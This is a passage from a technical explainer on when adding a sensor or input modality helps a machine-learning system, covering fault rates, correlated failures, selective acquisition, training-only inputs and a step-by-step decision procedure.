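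Different faults need different checks. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin and recommend:

- measures of each sensor's own health for broken hardware and bad weather;
- comparisons between sensors for calibration errors, since a lidar that has shifted on its mount still produces a clean scan;
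- checks of timestamps and frame order for software faults.

The last of these can catch a frozen camera that keeps sending its final good frame, which looks normal. Possenti and colleagues also warn of combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which a check designed for single faults may miss.

### Estimating how often inputs fail

The share of time a sensor supplies bad data depends on how often faults begin and how long they last. *CATS* (2025), a security framework for cars that share sensor data, cites a 10% failure rate for lidars over ten years and assumes that other cars take 250 seconds to stop trusting a car with a faulty sensor. At roughly 1% a year, a lidar would be broken and still trusted about 0.000008% of the time. If nobody noticed the fault for a month, the share would be about 0.08%, roughly ten thousand times as much. The 10% figure is second-hand,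 and it covers only failures of the sensor itself, so fog and dirt could easily matter more.

Since each kind of fault does its own amount of harm, it needs its own term:

$$\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big)G - \sum_i p_i L_i$$

Suppose a camera adds 1 point when it works properly, but its images are too dark in 10% of cases (a loss of 0.5 points), it is switched off in 5% (2.5) and it is badly out of sync in 2% (10). The average benefit is $0.83 - 0.05 - 0.125 - 0.20$, or about 0.46 points. Poor synchronisation is the rarest fault but lowers the average most, so fixing it would help more than buying a better night camera.

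Maintenance records are a good source for these rates if somebody reads them closely. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), researchers reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff. They wanted to estimate the beta factor, which is the share of failures in which several components of the same type fail from one cause within a limited time. An industry handbook had put it at 5% to 7%, but the researchers recommend 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. For both gas detectors and fire detectors, they recommend 15% instead of 7%.

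Shared faults make redundancy much less effective. If two detectors are each faulty 1% of the time and their faults are independent, both are faulty 0.01% of the time. If 7% of faults are shared (a beta factor of 7%) and last as long as other faults, this rises to about 0.08%. With a beta factor of 15%, it is about 0.16%. A camera and a lidar have fewer common causes of failure than two identical gas detectors, but they may still share a power supply or a computer, and the same weather may affect both. The rates of shared failure also differed greatly between sites, and some installations had none for certain equipment, so local records are a better guide than an average from elsewhere.

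If an engineer checks $n$ independent cases and finds no fault, the fault rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean cases therefore put it below 1%. Consecutive video frames do not count as independent cases, because a dirty lens affects all of them.

Simulated faults cannot supply these rates. Possenti and colleagues' software can inject 94 kinds of fault into recorded driving data at four levels of severity, but they have not calibrated the levels against real damaged sensors. They advise treating the results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to faults. Such tests help to estimate $L$, but $p$ has to be measured where the system runs.

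A fault can remove the data needed to judge its effect. Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, studied forecasts from networks of traffic and air-quality sensors. A failed sensor cannot report the value needed to check the forecast. In one traffic dataset, only 7.6% of the forecasts made during long outages could be scored. Of 30 statistical audits of performance during outages, 26 were inconclusive and the other four had no usable scores. Overall accuracy could look acceptable even though the forecasts were much less reliable during outages.

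### When an average is the wrong target

An average weights all errors equally, but some do much more harm than others. If an error that a faulty input causes is $c$ times as harmful as one that a clean input prevents, the break-even rate becomes $G/(G+cL)$. For the 2019 recogniser, setting $c = 10$ lowers the break-even rate from 28.6% to 3.8%.

Faults can also be concentrated among a few users. Suppose 5% of all video is faulty, but only because one user in ten has a camera that fails half the time. The recogniser gains an average of 0.83 points from video, but the user with the faulty camera loses 0.75 points while the other nine gain 1 point each.

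Because the benefit is linear in $p$, its expected value depends only on the expected fault rate. If there is an 80% chance that the rate is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 80%, the expected rate is 20% and the expected benefit is +0.30. But if the rate turns out to be 80%, the loss is 1.80 points. An operator who can spot this early and disconnect the camera avoids most of that loss, which raises the expected benefit to nearly 0.66. A reversible trial is therefore worth much more than a permanent installation when the fault rate is uncertain.

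Some systems have to meet a worst-case limit instead. If no single fault may push the model more than one point below the baseline, an input whose fault causes a 2.5-point loss fails the limit, however rare the fault is. Car makers have to consider two kinds of hazard from an added sensor. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a lidar in fog.

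A common way to guard against rare, severe failures is to build separate channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that merging cameras, radar and lidar into one channel gives overlapping views but no independence, since mud on one camera can spoil the combined result. Using two channels that can each work alone, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, would limit the damage to one channel.

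Whether they fail independently is another matter. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, give the chance that two channels are wrong at once. If each is wrong with a small probability $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it is about

$$\rho\,p + p^2$$

Suppose a car maker wants both channels to be wrong in at most one case in a million. Showing this directly takes about 3 million test cases without a joint failure. If the channels are independent, each needs an error rate of only one in a thousand, which takes about 3,700 cases per channel to show. But with a correlation of just 0.01, the joint failure rate is 11 times the limit. Showing that the correlation is low enough again takes about 3 million cases, so testing the channels separately doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

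Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects and found error correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Using separate training data lowered the correlation most, while using different architectures barely changed it. Giving the networks different views of a 3D digit lowered it further, but not enough to make their errors independent. These are toy tasks, and the researchers say the results do not transfer directly to cameras and lidar. Still, the results show that two channels can fail together even when every sensor is working properly, because some cases are hard for both.

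### Other costs, and using an input only when it helps

A new sensor also has to earn back its price and upkeep. Somebody has to calibrate it and clean it, and the system may have to wait for its data. If these costs equal $c$ points of accuracy per case, the break-even rate falls to

$$\frac{G-c}{G+L}$$

For the 2019 recogniser with $c = 0.3$, this is 20% instead of 28.6%. If $c$ is larger than $G$, the input is not worth having even if it never fails.

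Using the extra input only in some cases can reduce both the resources it needs and the exposure it adds. *Selective Sensor Acquisition for Multimodal Place Recognition* (2026) describes a place-recognition system that decides for each query whether to switch on a second sensor. Using the sensor for 25% of queries gave 55% of the improvement from using it all the time, and using it for 50% gave 81%. A fixed threshold for switching it on did not carry over between sensors and conditions, so the operator sets the share of queries that use the sensor and the system adjusts the threshold to match.

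If the 2019 recogniser could achieve the same 55% of its gain with video in 25% of cases, and faults struck those cases as often as any others, its break-even rate would rise to

$$\frac{0.55 \times 1}{0.55 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2.5} \approx 47\%$$

This is optimistic if a faulty video does more harm in difficult cases, which are the ones where the system would request video.

*Efficient Multimodal Inference through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion* (2026) applies a break-even rule to each case. A small model predicts the chance that another modality will help minus the chance that it will harm, subtracts the cost, and stops adding modalities when no option has a positive value. In medicine, each modality can be a test that a doctor orders separately. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) assigns a price to each test and selects tests one at a time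 within a budget for the patient.

Choosing one input at a time works well when each addition brings less than the one before. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) relies on this property holding approximately. The approach fails when two inputs are useful only together. If a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so a one-at-a-time rule would select neither. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) finds that such pairs are common. With five body sensors and 12 activities to recognise, 37% of cases needed a pair. Policies that weighed cost and chose one sensor at a time resolved at most 73% of cases. With a larger budget they reached 79%, while a method that also considered pairs resolved 85% and used 3.2 sensors per case instead of 2.8.

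The same approach can save energy. In *FUSIONSENSE* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a drone's colour and depth cameras send only the data that a larger model needs. To create training labels, the researchers blank out one camera at a time and check whether the larger model's decision changes. If it doesn't, the system can leave out that camera's data. Energy use fell by a factor of up to 33 when 1% of frames contained a vehicle. The savings were about 1.5 times those of the best earlier filter, so most of the reduction comes from not sending empty frames. The researchers assume the larger model's decisions are correct when they create the labels, so the labels can preserve an error that a bad input caused.

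Choosing which reconstructed inputs to use can work less well than leaving placeholders for the missing ones when only one input is available. DyMo, the method in *Inference-Time Dynamic Modality Selection for Incomplete Multimodal Classification* (2026), reconstructs missing inputs and then decides for each case which reconstructions to use. When Sui and colleagues tested it with only text available, it scored 61.3 on SNLI-VE and 48.8 on Hateful Memes, while using a placeholder scored 66.4 and 57.6. They point out that such methods usually have several remaining inputs to work from.

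### Using an input only in training

An engineer can also use the extra input during training and leave it out when the model is deployed, which is called learning with privileged information. A common method is distillation, in which a "teacher" network receives every input and a "student" network receives only the one that will be available after training. The student learns to match either the teacher's internal features or its output probabilities, which carry more detail than the correct answer alone.

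Training with an extra input and then running the model without it suits inputs that are easy to collect in a study but hard to collect every day. *ACESO* (2026), which detects episodes in which Parkinson's patients suddenly cannot move their feet, trains with wearable sensors and clinical notes but needs only video in use. *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation for Cost Preserving X Ray Inference* (2026) uses CT scans to train a model that later takes only X-rays. *Dynamic Influence-Weighted Distillation for Single-IMU Activity Recognition* (2026) uses sensors all over the body to train a model that later needs only one.

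Adding video can reduce errors in speech recognition. Chang and colleagues' cascade makes 7.4 fewer errors per hundred words than the audio-only model when video is present and 2.5 fewer when it is absent, so about a third of the improvement remains without video. They also list a 2022 recogniser by Shi and colleagues whose error rate on sound alone was 1.3% after training with video and 1.5% after training without it.

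An input that the finished model never receives cannot fail in use, though errors in the training data can still reach the student through the teacher. It also cannot rescue the model when another input fails. If training alone brings a benefit of $T$, it pays to install the input as well only if

$$p < \frac{G-T}{G+L}$$

With $G = 1$, $L = 2.5$ and $T = 0.4$, the limit is 17%. Between 17% and 28.6%, adding the camera still improves on the original baseline, but a model that uses video only during training does better.

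### A procedure for deciding

1. State what each kind of error costs and whether any worst-case limit applies. If one does, no average can override it.
2. Train and tune a baseline on each input alone, with as much care as the multimodal model. This need not be expensive: Sui and colleagues' text-only models for SNLI-VE each took about half an hour to train.
3. List the ways each input can fail, including wrong content and causes that affect several inputs at once. Keep some of these faults out of training.
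4. Score the multimodal model and the baseline on the same cases in all four situations, and calculate a margin of error for each difference. If the gain is smaller than its margin, collect more data or leave the input out.
5. Estimate how often each situation occurs, using records from the place of use. Write down a range instead of a single figure, and count joint faults directly instead of multiplying the separate rates.
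6. Calculate the average benefit at both ends of the range and subtract the running costs.
7. If the benefit is positive throughout and the system meets every worst-case limit, add the input. If not, repeat the calculation with a check and fallback, with training on missing inputs, with selective use, and with the input in training only. Keep the simpler model if none of these helps.
8. If the answer changes within the range, run both models side by side on live data, act only on the simpler one, and count the faults until the range is narrow enough.
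9. After installation, keep logging faults and repeat the comparison whenever the fault rate changes or somebody improves the baseline.
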